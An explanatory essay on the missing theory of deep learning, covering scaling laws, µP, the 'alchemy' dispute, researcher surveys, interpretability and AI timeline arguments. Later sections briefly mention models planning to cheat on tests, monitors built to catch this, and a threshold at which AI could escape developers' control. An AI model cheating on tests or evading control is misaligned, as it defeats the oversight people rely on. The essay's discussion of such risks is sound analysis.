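Nobody knows why the loss follows this kind of curve or what determines *α*. One proposal is that *α* depends on *d*, the number of independent ways the data can vary. A network with *N* parameters can divide the range of possibilities into about *N* patches, each about *N*^(−1/*d*) wide. Narrower patches mean smaller errors, so the loss falls as a power of *N*, and more slowly when *d* is large. Other proposals start from how often different skills are useful, or from how networks pack many concepts into few neurons.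 The network's design and the training method may matter too.

Predicting *α* before training would be a good test of these ideas, because this single number depends on almost everything. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher in the area, argues that a correct prediction would suggest that theorists had found the right concepts. No theory can yet reliably predict *α* for realistic networks.

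A scaling law also doesn't show which abilities a model will gain or when. Suppose that one word in 10,000 in the training text is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that learning to multiply perfectly cuts a model's loss on those words from 5 to 0. The average loss then falls by 5/10,000 = 0.0005, which is far too small to notice in the table above, although a user would notice that the model had learned to multiply.

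This is compatible with a smooth curve. The same essay describes a view on which the loss falls in many small jumps, one for each ability that the model learns abruptly, like the patterns in a linear network. Thousands of these jumps at different times would add up to a smooth-looking curve. If this is right, a company could know the next model's loss to two decimal places and still be surprised by what the model can do. Even a theory that predicted *α* exactly would not help much in predicting those abilities unless it also predicted the jumps.

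### Training settings and shared patterns

Theory has probably helped engineers most in choosing hyperparameters, the settings for a training run. These include the step size, the number of examples the network sees before each step, and the width of its layers. A bad step size can ruin a run, and trying ten of them would be very expensive on a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train.

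Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how the settings should change with width. Their method, µP, extends the idea of dividing by *N* to networks with many layers. They tested it on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. As the transformers became wider, the best step size shrank with the usual settings but stayed nearly the same with µP, so an engineer can find a good step size on a small network and use it on a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

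Theorists can also partly explain how the step size affects training. Near the bottom of a valley where the loss is ½*λx*², a step of size *η* turns *x* into (1 − *ηλ*)*x*. If the curvature *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the one before. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 21, for instance, each step multiplies *x* by −1.1, so training should diverge. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the curvature often rises to about 2/*η* (20 in this example) and then stays close to it. Later work showed that the overshooting pushes the network toward flatter parts of the landscape, which keeps training from diverging. It is still unclear why the curvature rises in realistic networks. These results are for training in which every step uses all the data, which is not how companies train large models.

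In the last of the five lines of work, researchers look for patterns that very different networks share. Diffusion models, for example, create pictures by gradually removing noise, and models with different designs produced nearly identical pictures when researchers gave them the same random noise. Vision models and language models learn from different kinds of data, but their internal representations become more similar as the models improve. This is encouraging for theorists, since a theory can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the result. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and that nobody knows how far it extends.

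### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have argued for years about whether the lack of a theory is a failing. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that people were using methods that worked without knowing why. LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, replied that it was wrong to insult a whole community for not having solved a problem yet. He compared this to criticizing James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being one of the physicists who later explained heat. LeCun said Rahimi should work on a theory if he was unhappy about the lack of one.

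Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said his talk was a plea for help, because the task was overwhelming for a small group. He also denied that the problem was one of theory, and said "math for math's sake" would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that people could use to explain their methods to one another, because the field looked like magic to newcomers.

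Simon and colleagues, like many others, compare deep learning to the steam engine, which people built before they had a theory of how it worked. The comparison is a good reason not to give up on a theory of deep learning just because the technology came first. It doesn't show that a theory will come, since people remember the technologies that led to great theories and forget the others.

Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy when doctors also use treatments they can't fully explain. He answers that scientists in other fields can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the molecule or the cell. When a neural network does something strange, researchers often can't tell whether to look at single neurons, the way layers interact, the training method or the data. The parts are also harder to describe, because the long lists of numbers inside a network have no meaning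 as obvious as an electron's mass or charge. Describing the problem this way seems fairer than calling it alchemy, because it identifies what researchers lack.

### What researchers said in 2023

Six years after the dispute, researchers still disagreed about whether the field had made much progress. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023) asked why the field had not made progress toward understanding deep learning, and whether it ever would. Three of the six researchers who answered rejected the premise.

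Andrew Gordon Wilson objected most strongly. He said that almost everything people call mysterious about deep learning also happens in older kinds of models. For example, statisticians had long used models with more parameters than data points, and some simple linear models, like some networks, get worse on new data as they grow and then get better again. Wilson's explanation is that a model can be very flexible and still be biased toward simple solutions, so it memorizes only when it finds no simple rule that fits.

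Zachary Lipton was much less impressed, saying that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, at least not enough to guide practitioners reliably, and that practice had since changed dramatically. Both could be right, because Wilson was mainly talking about explanations of what researchers had already observed, and Lipton about advice they could follow before running an experiment.

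Lipton also argued that people exaggerate how well they understood older methods. Before deep learning, experts chose by hand which features of an image or a text a model would use, and that choice mattered more than the model. Nobody had a theory of how to choose good features. Deep networks learn their own features, so explaining how the model works now includes explaining how it arrives at them.

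Two of the six doubted that people could ever understand trained networks in detail. Alex Smola called it "mission impossible" in general. Max Welling expected some progress but thought people might have to accept systems whose reasoning they find very hard to follow. He was not too worried, as long as there were ways to certify the systems for particular uses, and said he boards airplanes without knowing how their software works. The comparison has a weakness, since other people do know how that software works.

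The researchers had different views on whether a theory would be useful. Kyunghyun Cho said theory had already been useful, and gave the example of vanishing gradients. The gradient is the signal used to adjust a network, and it passes backward through the layers. If it halves at every layer, then after 50 layers only about a quadrillionth of it is left, and the early layers learn almost nothing. Researchers studied the problem during the 1990s, and engineers now reduce it with shortcuts that let the signal skip layers. Preetum Nakkiran thought a rich theory would almost certainly be useful eventually, but that trying too hard to be useful now would distract theorists from finding one.

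Nakkiran also pointed out that nobody has defined what the theory should be about. If "deep network" includes every possible design, some of those networks can imitate any computer, so the theory would have to cover everything any computer could learn. If it includes only the designs people use today, the theory may be out of date in a few years. Wilson likewise doubted that many researchers would agree on what a theory of deep learning means.

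The editors chose whom to interview, so these six answers don't show how common each view is.

### Objections and replies in 2026

Simon and colleagues list ten open questions that they expect a theory to answer within the next decade. These include how to predict the exponents of scaling laws, how to define the features that networks learn, and why some training methods work better than others. They concede that many people think such a theory is impossible or not worth the effort. According to *Quick Paper Review*, pessimism about theory is common "basically everywhere", including among people who build AI and academics who used to work on theory. This is the impression of one writer, though one who knows the field well.

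One objection is that clever people have tried for decades to find a theory and failed. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that more people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This answers the claim that a theory is impossible, but it is weaker support for the ten-year forecast, because a field that needs several decades to develop could easily need another three.

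Another objection is that theorists understand only primitive networks, which are nothing like a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of language models will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful. The evidence for this is mixed. Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a blog post from the company where Simon works, reports that developers use µP to train production-scale language models. *Quick Paper Review* calls the applications weak, though it accepts µP as an exception. Its author had heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models. The review also says that people could have found µP by trial and error or from a toy model.

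A few days later, the same reviewer partly backed down. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* explains that µP came out of a longer tradition of research on infinitely wide networks, rather than from one brilliant person alone. A tradition that has built on its own results and made correct predictions is more likely to do so again. But the reviewer still thinks a theory of why networks do well on new data, why some designs work and which features networks learn is "far from established".

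Readers of this second essay argued over whether singular learning theory had already explained why networks do well on new data. The theory starts from the fact that many different parameter settings can make a network behave the same way. Simple solutions correspond to more of these settings, so they should be easier to find. One of the theory's defenders replied that it shows a huge network can do well on new data, but doesn't yet explain why real networks do. Its results are about an idealized method that weighs all possible settings, whereas real training follows a single path of decreasing error.

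The most important disagreement is about scope. Some critics say that a theory of tiny changes to parameters will never explain a model's behavior. Simon and colleagues reply that science needs several levels of explanation, and they compare their own work, learning mechanics, to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. *Quick Paper Review* takes this as a concession, arguing that even a completely successful learning mechanics would fall short of a theory of deep learning if it doesn't try to discover how a particular network solves a problem. That is a fair criticism of Simon and colleagues' title, but both sides seem to agree that learning mechanics might explain why training works and perhaps how the loss falls, and would contribute less to explaining what a given model is doing.

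Some researchers think the missing piece is a theory of data. Very different networks learn the same tasks about equally well, which suggests that the explanation lies in the data. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. In the discussion under *Quick Paper Review*, one reader argued that researchers should study the data, since sophisticated theories of learning had explained so little about language models. The reviewer answered that a rock exposed to the same data learns nothing, so the learner must matter too, and asked why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists.

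Nobody has a good theory of data yet. The closest that *thoughts on learning mechanics* can find is the single-index model, in which the answer depends on only one combination of the inputs:

*y* = *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

For example, a rule for approving loans might add up a weighted score from an applicant's income, debts and age, then apply a cutoff. For rules like this, theorists can prove how hard it is for a network to find the right weights. But human language surely depends on far more than one weighted combination of inputs.

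The remaining objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts are more likely to make the breakthroughs together with AI. They also think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems. They wrote this in April 2026, before AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the objection is now harder to dismiss. But those problems were precise statements that a computer could check, whereas a theory of deep learning has no agreed statement to prove, and much of the work is choosing the right concepts.

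### What survey evidence there is

None of the main surveys of AI researchers, including ESPAI and LEAP, appears to include a direct question about whether theory will catch up with practice. The closest is in the 2023 ESPAI, where Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's particular choice. They defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand.

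| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

61% thought it unlikely, and one in five thought it likely. Respondents were more hopeful about 2043, with a median estimate of a 50% chance that people could trust at least some advanced systems to explain their actions accurately. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the 2043 question was about "at least some" systems, which is an easier condition to meet than the other question's "typical" systems.

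The question is about what happens inside a given model, so the answers don't show whether researchers expect a theory of why training works. A researcher might expect theorists to explain scaling laws by 2028 and still doubt that a chatbot will be able to explain its mortgage advice. Engineers might also find a reliable way to read a model's reasons without knowing how training produced them.

A plausible explanation from the model is not enough either. Melanie Mitchell, whom Goldblum and colleagues also interviewed, said that nothing guarantees that a language model's account of its reasoning matches what it actually did. Cho agreed, but thought that people could manage without knowing the true reasons, as doctors do when they prescribe drugs that have passed trials even though nobody knows how they work. But trials work best when the patients resemble those who will later take the drug,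 and an AI system that people use for thousands of purposes is harder to test in this way.

### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability researchers have found many understandable mechanisms inside large models. Nguyen says this knowledge could help, for example, to correct a fact that a model has stored, steer its behavior, or find out why it invents things. But he points out that several explanations often fit the same behavior, and that researchers tend to come up with them afterward instead of testing them in advance. Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative. They say it relies on assumptions that a mathematical theory could test, such as that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's internal numbers, and that only a few concepts are active at a time.

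In 2023 Lipton said that tests of whether interpretability methods helped people in realistic settings had produced overwhelmingly negative results, and that companies often used the methods to reassure customers. Nakkiran doubted that deep learning would ever be interpretable in the strong sense that a person could write a program about as good as the best language models without using any data. But he thought interpretability might grow into a theory as its results became more general and precise.

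Anthropic has one of the best-known interpretability teams. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to account completely for a model's mechanisms, and was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

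This is real progress, but the ESPAI question was about knowing the true reasons for a model's choices, which requires correct explanations. A monitor that detects when a model is probably planning to cheat on a test can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong and can't identify the reason. With 2028 just over a year away, the 61% who thought users would probably not have correct explanations by then look likely to be right.

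## What the lack of theory implies about how near transformative AI is

People who agree that deep learning lacks a theory draw conflicting conclusions about when transformative AI will arrive. Some think it must be far off, and others think engineers will build it by trial and error. Some say nobody can give a date, and others say AI could pass a dangerous point before anyone noticed. The missing theory should make us less sure of any date, but it is a poor reason to move that date earlier or later.

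### The argument that something essential is missing

The case for a long wait goes like this:

1. Present methods lack something that human-level AI needs.
2. Scaling won't supply it, so researchers need new understanding.
3. New understanding comes slowly.
4. Transformative AI is therefore far off.

The best-known evidence for the first two steps comes from the March 2025 report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In its survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a finding about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

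The question was also only about scaling. A researcher who expects larger models plus a few modest improvements to reach AGI could have answered "unlikely". AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* defines current methods differently, including any known technique that involves no "qualitatively new ideas". The word "scaling" is also vague. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies it to giving a model more computing power while it answers, which others might call a new method.

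AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of its 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and that about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, and AAAI (2025) warns that such self-selection can bias the results. If a similar share chose the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

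In the survey that Tech Brew covered, 51% said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The question didn't specify a deadline or a method, so this result is compatible with a majority of researchers doubting scaling.

Interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 give more of the reasoning. The interviewer chose people from machine learning, neuroscience, philosophy and other fields for the variety of their arguments, so the results don't show how common each view was. Together they named 40 limitations of deep learning. Their disagreements went back to five open questions:

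- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether the way they generalize is a good sign
- whether they can build models of cause and effect, and need to
- whether planning will emerge from training in complex enough environments
- whether a system has to learn by acting in the real world

Optimists and pessimists often cited networks' success on new test data. Optimists took this to show that a network had found a useful description of the world, while pessimists pointed out that the new data closely resembled the old. Pessimists also cited the lack of theory, and doubted that trial and error could lead researchers to a goal as poorly defined as intelligence.

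Yann LeCun makes one of the most detailed versions of the argument. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he describes three problems with language models. One is that they are built to predict every detail. This works for text, because a model can give a probability to each possible next word, but no model can do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks a machine should instead make more abstract predictions that leave out unpredictable details. For example, a driver expects the car ahead to brake without predicting how the light will fall on its bumper.

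He also thinks language models lack a proper world model. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A robot with one could work out that lifting a tray will spill the glass on it, and move the glass first. The remaining problem is that developers correct a model's mistakes by training it on experts' answers, and there are always more questions than experts can answer.

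LeCun's proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains a network to produce an abstract description of its input and to predict the description of what comes next. The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the network can make every prediction correct by giving everything the same useless description. LeCun now chairs a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, so he has a stake in new designs, just as the heads of other companies have a stake in present ones.

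### Which limitations remain

Some of these limitations have disappeared since people named them. The table lists examples from the interviews and the AAAI study. The AAAI examples come from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

| Limitation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building and analyzing sentences by the rules of grammar | Gone |
| Long chains of reasoning | Mostly gone in mathematics, where a computer can check each step; less clear elsewhere |
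| Planning over long periods | Much smaller, since AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours |
| Learning continually and keeping memories | Remains, though developers can attach an external memory |
| Reasoning about cause and effect | Disputed |
| Acting in the physical world | Remains; AI does not yet wire houses |

IEEE TechNav's *Artificial general intelligence* still lists persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities that people most often say scaling alone won't provide. It adds that the dispute over causal reasoning is hard to settle because a system's success on a test doesn't show how it solved the problem.

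The pessimists' claims about the pace of progress have held up less well than their claims about which abilities AI lacks. In 2025, Stuart Russell, who helped organize the AAAI report, told Live Science that gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026. Russell could reply that developers achieved much of this by rewarding correct answers and giving models more time to reason, rather than by making models larger. That would defend his claim about scaling but weaken the case that transformative AI is far off, because the new methods arrived quickly.

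Russell's deeper objection was that present networks represent a concept piece by piece and leave gaps. His example was that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" programs at the board game Go. The 2026 proofs don't refute this objection, because a system with large gaps can still solve a famous problem as long as a proof checker rejects its mistakes.

### Why missing ideas need not mean a long wait

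The weakest part of the argument is the claim that new understanding comes slowly, because it conflates new designs with new theories. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without a theory of why it would work so well. LeCun says AI needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs", and these could be designs like the transformer. In October 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. His timeline was shorter than that of most researchers in the big surveys, even though he is one of the best-known critics of scaling.

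The number of missing ideas doesn't determine the date either. Suppose that AI needs three breakthroughs, that each takes five years on average, and that each has the same chance of arriving in any year. If researchers can start on each one only after finishing the last, the expected wait is 15 years. If they can work on all three at once, it is

5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 9 years

A delay of several decades is possible, but the list of limitations gives no reason to think it likely. Someone who expects a long wait could argue that five years is too optimistic, because LeCun says an idea can take up to thirty years to change an industry and gives deep learning as an example. But a lack of data and computing power held deep learning back for much of that time, and researchers now have plenty of both.

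The last step of the argument is also doubtful, because AI could transform the economy without being AGI, as the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) seem to expect. For example, a system with no memory of past conversations could still transform medicine or software.

### The argument that engineers don't need a theory

Others think the lack of theory will hardly slow AI down. They argue that progress so far has come from scaling and experimentation, and that the same methods will produce the remaining progress. Simon and colleagues, who want and expect a theory, concede that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

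History offers some support for the view that transformative AI could arrive before a theory of deep learning. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work heat can do in 1824, and physicists stated the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850, when Britain already had thousands of miles of railway. The comparison is relevant because transformative AI means a change as large as the industrial revolution, which was well under way before anyone had a theory of its most famous machine.

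But Newcomen and Watt could easily tell whether a change to an engine had helped, by weighing the coal it burned and measuring the water it pumped. AI developers have a similar advantage in mathematics and programming, but they have no such way to measure whether a machine gives wise advice about a divorce. When developers have neither a theory nor a good test, trial and error can go on for a long time without improving anything.

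Extrapolation can also fail completely. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold by heating and mixing substances. No chemical process can do this, but nobody could be sure until physicists understood the atomic nucleus. An alchemist who argued that better furnaces would eventually produce gold, because they had always produced better metals, would have been extrapolating a real trend toward an impossible goal.

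Carnot's theory shows what engineers lacked before 1824. For an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and gives it off at *T*꜀, the largest possible efficiency is

1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

An engine working between 100 °C (373 K) and 30 °C (303 K) can turn at most 19% of its heat into work. Raising the hotter temperature to 200 °C (473 K) raises the limit to 36%. An engineer who knows this can tell how much improvement is left and where to look for it. Nobody can do the same for deep learning. Present methods might be close to their limit or far below it, as Newcomen's engine was.

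*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that there is such a limit. It accepts that scaling has been very successful at "coverage", the range of things a model can do, but says it is weak at giving systems autonomy and the ability to change their own structure. It compares scaling to "a very long pier", which goes a long way out but never reaches the other shore. The comparison illustrates the claim but is not yet evidence for it, because someone who believes in scaling would say that the pier is an unfinished bridge. The only ways to find out which is right are to keep scaling or to have a theory of deep learning.

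Practical limits on scaling may matter sooner. *From AGI to ASI* suggests the central question is whether scaling can continue for long enough, not whether it would suffice. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At five times a year, a model trained in 2031 would use 3,125 times as much as one trained in 2026, and better chips would provide only part of that increase. According to an estimate in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, language models may also exhaust the supply of high-quality, human-written public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to replace it with AI-generated text. A theory might help by showing how models could learn more from less data and computing power, but shortages of money, electricity and data could still slow scaling.

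Whether a theory exists is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive. A technology can transform the world before anyone explains it, but this doesn't show that deep learning will. A theory doesn't guarantee a technology either. Physicists have understood since the 1930s how nuclear fusion powers the stars, and there is still no commercial fusion power station.

### The argument that every date is a guess

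A third group concludes that the question of timing has no answer. They argue that a forecaster needs either a theory that connects present research to future abilities or experience of similar events. Nobody has such a theory or has seen human-level AI arrive before, so they regard the dates in surveys as guesses, however many people give them.

AI Impacts largely accepts this description of its own survey. It says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. But people have to make decisions anyway, so it recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for closer study, and not acting on the exact numbers. This seems right.

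Some evidence suggests that forecasters guess by habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding, from a small set of predictions, that people tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The 2023 round of ESPAI fits this pattern, giving an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 24 years, and so does LEAP's 2026 forecast, which is also 24 years away. But the ESPAI respondents of 2016 and 2022 gave 45 and 37 years, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

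People can forecast from a pattern that continues without having a theory to explain it, and the argument's main mistake is to assume they can't. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, more than two thousand years before Newton explained gravity. AI progress has followed some patterns too. According to METR, the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

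If this trend continues, the wait until AI can handle a task of length *H* is

*months = D × log₂(H / H₀)*

where *H*₀ is the present length and *D* is the doubling time in months. When LEAP's panelists began answering in April 2026, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. If that length also doubles every seven months, it reaches eight hours after 7 × log₂(8/1.5) ≈ 17 months, in September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Either they expected the trend to slow down or they gave it little weight. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither group's members typically did better than a rule that simply extended the trend, so ignoring it needs a good reason.

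Longer tasks show the limits of the method. The next table starts from the 3.1 hours that Anthropic's Mythos model achieved in May 2026. It also includes a four-month doubling time because progress may have sped up.

| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | July 2028 | August 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | October 2031 | June 2029 |

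Choosing a task length of a year instead of a week changes the date by about three years on the slower trend, and no measurement shows which length matters for transformative AI. A machine that can work alone for a week could perhaps run a company, because most projects divide into weekly pieces, but even a year may not be enough, because some skills take people a career to learn. The trend gives a reasonable date for when AI will reach a given task length, but forecasters still have to guess how task length relates to transformative AI, which is where a theory would be most useful.

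Trends can also break, and a method that assumes they will continue can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Developers who know that people are watching a benchmark may also raise their scores without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

These are reasons to give a wide range of dates, including early ones. Someone who says that nobody can predict AI progress can't also be confident that transformative AI is fifty years away. One of the more optimistic experts in the 2019–2020 interviews made this point about people who gave human-level AI a 0.1% chance within a decade. They agreed that such forecasts are very uncertain, but to be that sure, they had to reject nearly every view on which progress might be fast.

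### The argument that a threshold could pass unnoticed

Some people see the lack of a theory as a reason to believe the precipice claim. AI might become dangerous at some level of ability, for example when it can escape its developers' control. Without a theory, nobody knows where that level is or whether the next model will reach it, so developers could cross it without noticing. On this view, people should therefore assume that they are close to it.

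Scientists have been surprised in this way before. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Their theory of nuclear reactions was excellent apart from this mistake, and AI developers have much less theory to rely on.

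Smooth trends are the main evidence on the other side. If abilities grow gradually, developers should see a dangerous one coming. Researchers once reported that language models acquired some abilities suddenly as they grew, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues suggesting that the jumps may come from how people score the answers. Suppose that an answer is 20 symbols long, that a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and that the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. The chance of credit is *p*²⁰:

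| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who measured single symbols would see steady progress and could predict an ability that would seem to appear from almost nowhere if they looked only at whole answers.

This is reassuring only up to a point, because real-world tasks often require every part to be right. A cyberattack with 20 steps fails if any step fails, so its chance of success can also rise from 1% to 82% while the model gets only slightly better at each step. Because the model improves gradually at each step, somebody measuring the right steps could predict this rise, but without a theory, developers have to guess which steps to measure.

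Companies also test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but a test can find only the dangers somebody thought to look for. A new ability also usually exists inside a company before the public gets it, and testing before release doesn't prevent harm from a model the company is already using for its own research.

Even a threshold that a company defines in advance can be hard to recognize. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the acceleration of AI research, and Anthropic and METR disagreed about how close the company was to it. People did notice the acceleration, which counts against the idea that such a threshold would be invisible.

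None of this shows that a dangerous threshold is near. People may know too little to rule it out, but calling it likely requires evidence about AI. Suppose such a threshold lies somewhere within the next ten tenfold increases in computing power and is equally likely to fall in each. The next increase then has a 10% chance of crossing it. If the range is thirty increases instead, the chance is about 3%. If there is only a 50% chance that such a threshold exists at all, both figures halve. Ignorance alone gives no basis for choosing among these estimates.

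A small chance can still justify doing something. If a precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk, it is worth paying up to

*p × r × L*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe and *L* is the loss. For a loss of $50 trillion and a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk, this comes to $50 billion if the probability is 1% and $500 billion if it is 10%. Neither case requires the catastrophe to be likely, but the probability still decides how much to spend and whether more drastic steps, such as stopping development, make sense.

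Policy experts often reason this way. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a panel that disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, but several members thought that experts' shortening forecasts strengthened the case for early, precautionary planning. Defense planners likewise prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends deciding in advance which events should make governments change their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. This is a sensible response to an unknown threshold because people can observe such events. The argument from ignorance supports such preparations, but not the claim that AI is about to cross the threshold.

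### If AI supplies the missing theory

AI can now prove famous mathematical conjectures and seems to be speeding up AI research, so it might also help to explain deep learning. Some of this work suits AI well. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every parameter of a network at every step of training and repeat experiments freely. An AI system could propose a formula for how fast the loss falls, test it by training a thousand small networks, and discard it if it fails. Such a test is less certain than checking a proof, but much faster than testing a theory about the economy or the climate.

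It is harder to say whether AI could come up with the right concepts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a strong version of the missing-ideas argument, in which present systems can't reach AGI or invent the designs that would, so people would have to make the breakthroughs. LeCun expects AI to be a research assistant "for a long time", with people choosing the problems. The 2026 proofs are some evidence against this version, though inventing a better design, like finding a theory, is a much vaguer task than proving a conjecture.

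If AI can do this work, the argument for a long wait loses its most important premise, that understanding comes slowly. AI could also undermine the argument without understanding anything, because a company could let thousands of AI agents try new designs and keep whichever worked best. That would make the old method of trial and error much faster, and it would strengthen the view that engineers don't need a theory. A theory might help them go faster still, but it could also reveal a limit, as Carnot's did, and show that present methods will never reach human-level AI.

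A theory of deep learning would give forecasters a better basis for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but it might come too late to be of much use. An AI able to work out such a theory would probably be close to automating AI research already, so by then the transformation would be imminent or already under way.

The same problem of timing affects safety. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory will help people regulate AI, because it is hard to regulate something nobody can clearly describe. But the system that discovers the theory might already be past the dangerous threshold, and people might not understand what it had written. They could still test the theory by using it to predict what a new model will be able to do, then training the model. After enough correct predictions, they would have good reason to trust the theory about ordinary abilities, but less reason to trust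 it about the most dangerous ones, since nobody can safely check those predictions.
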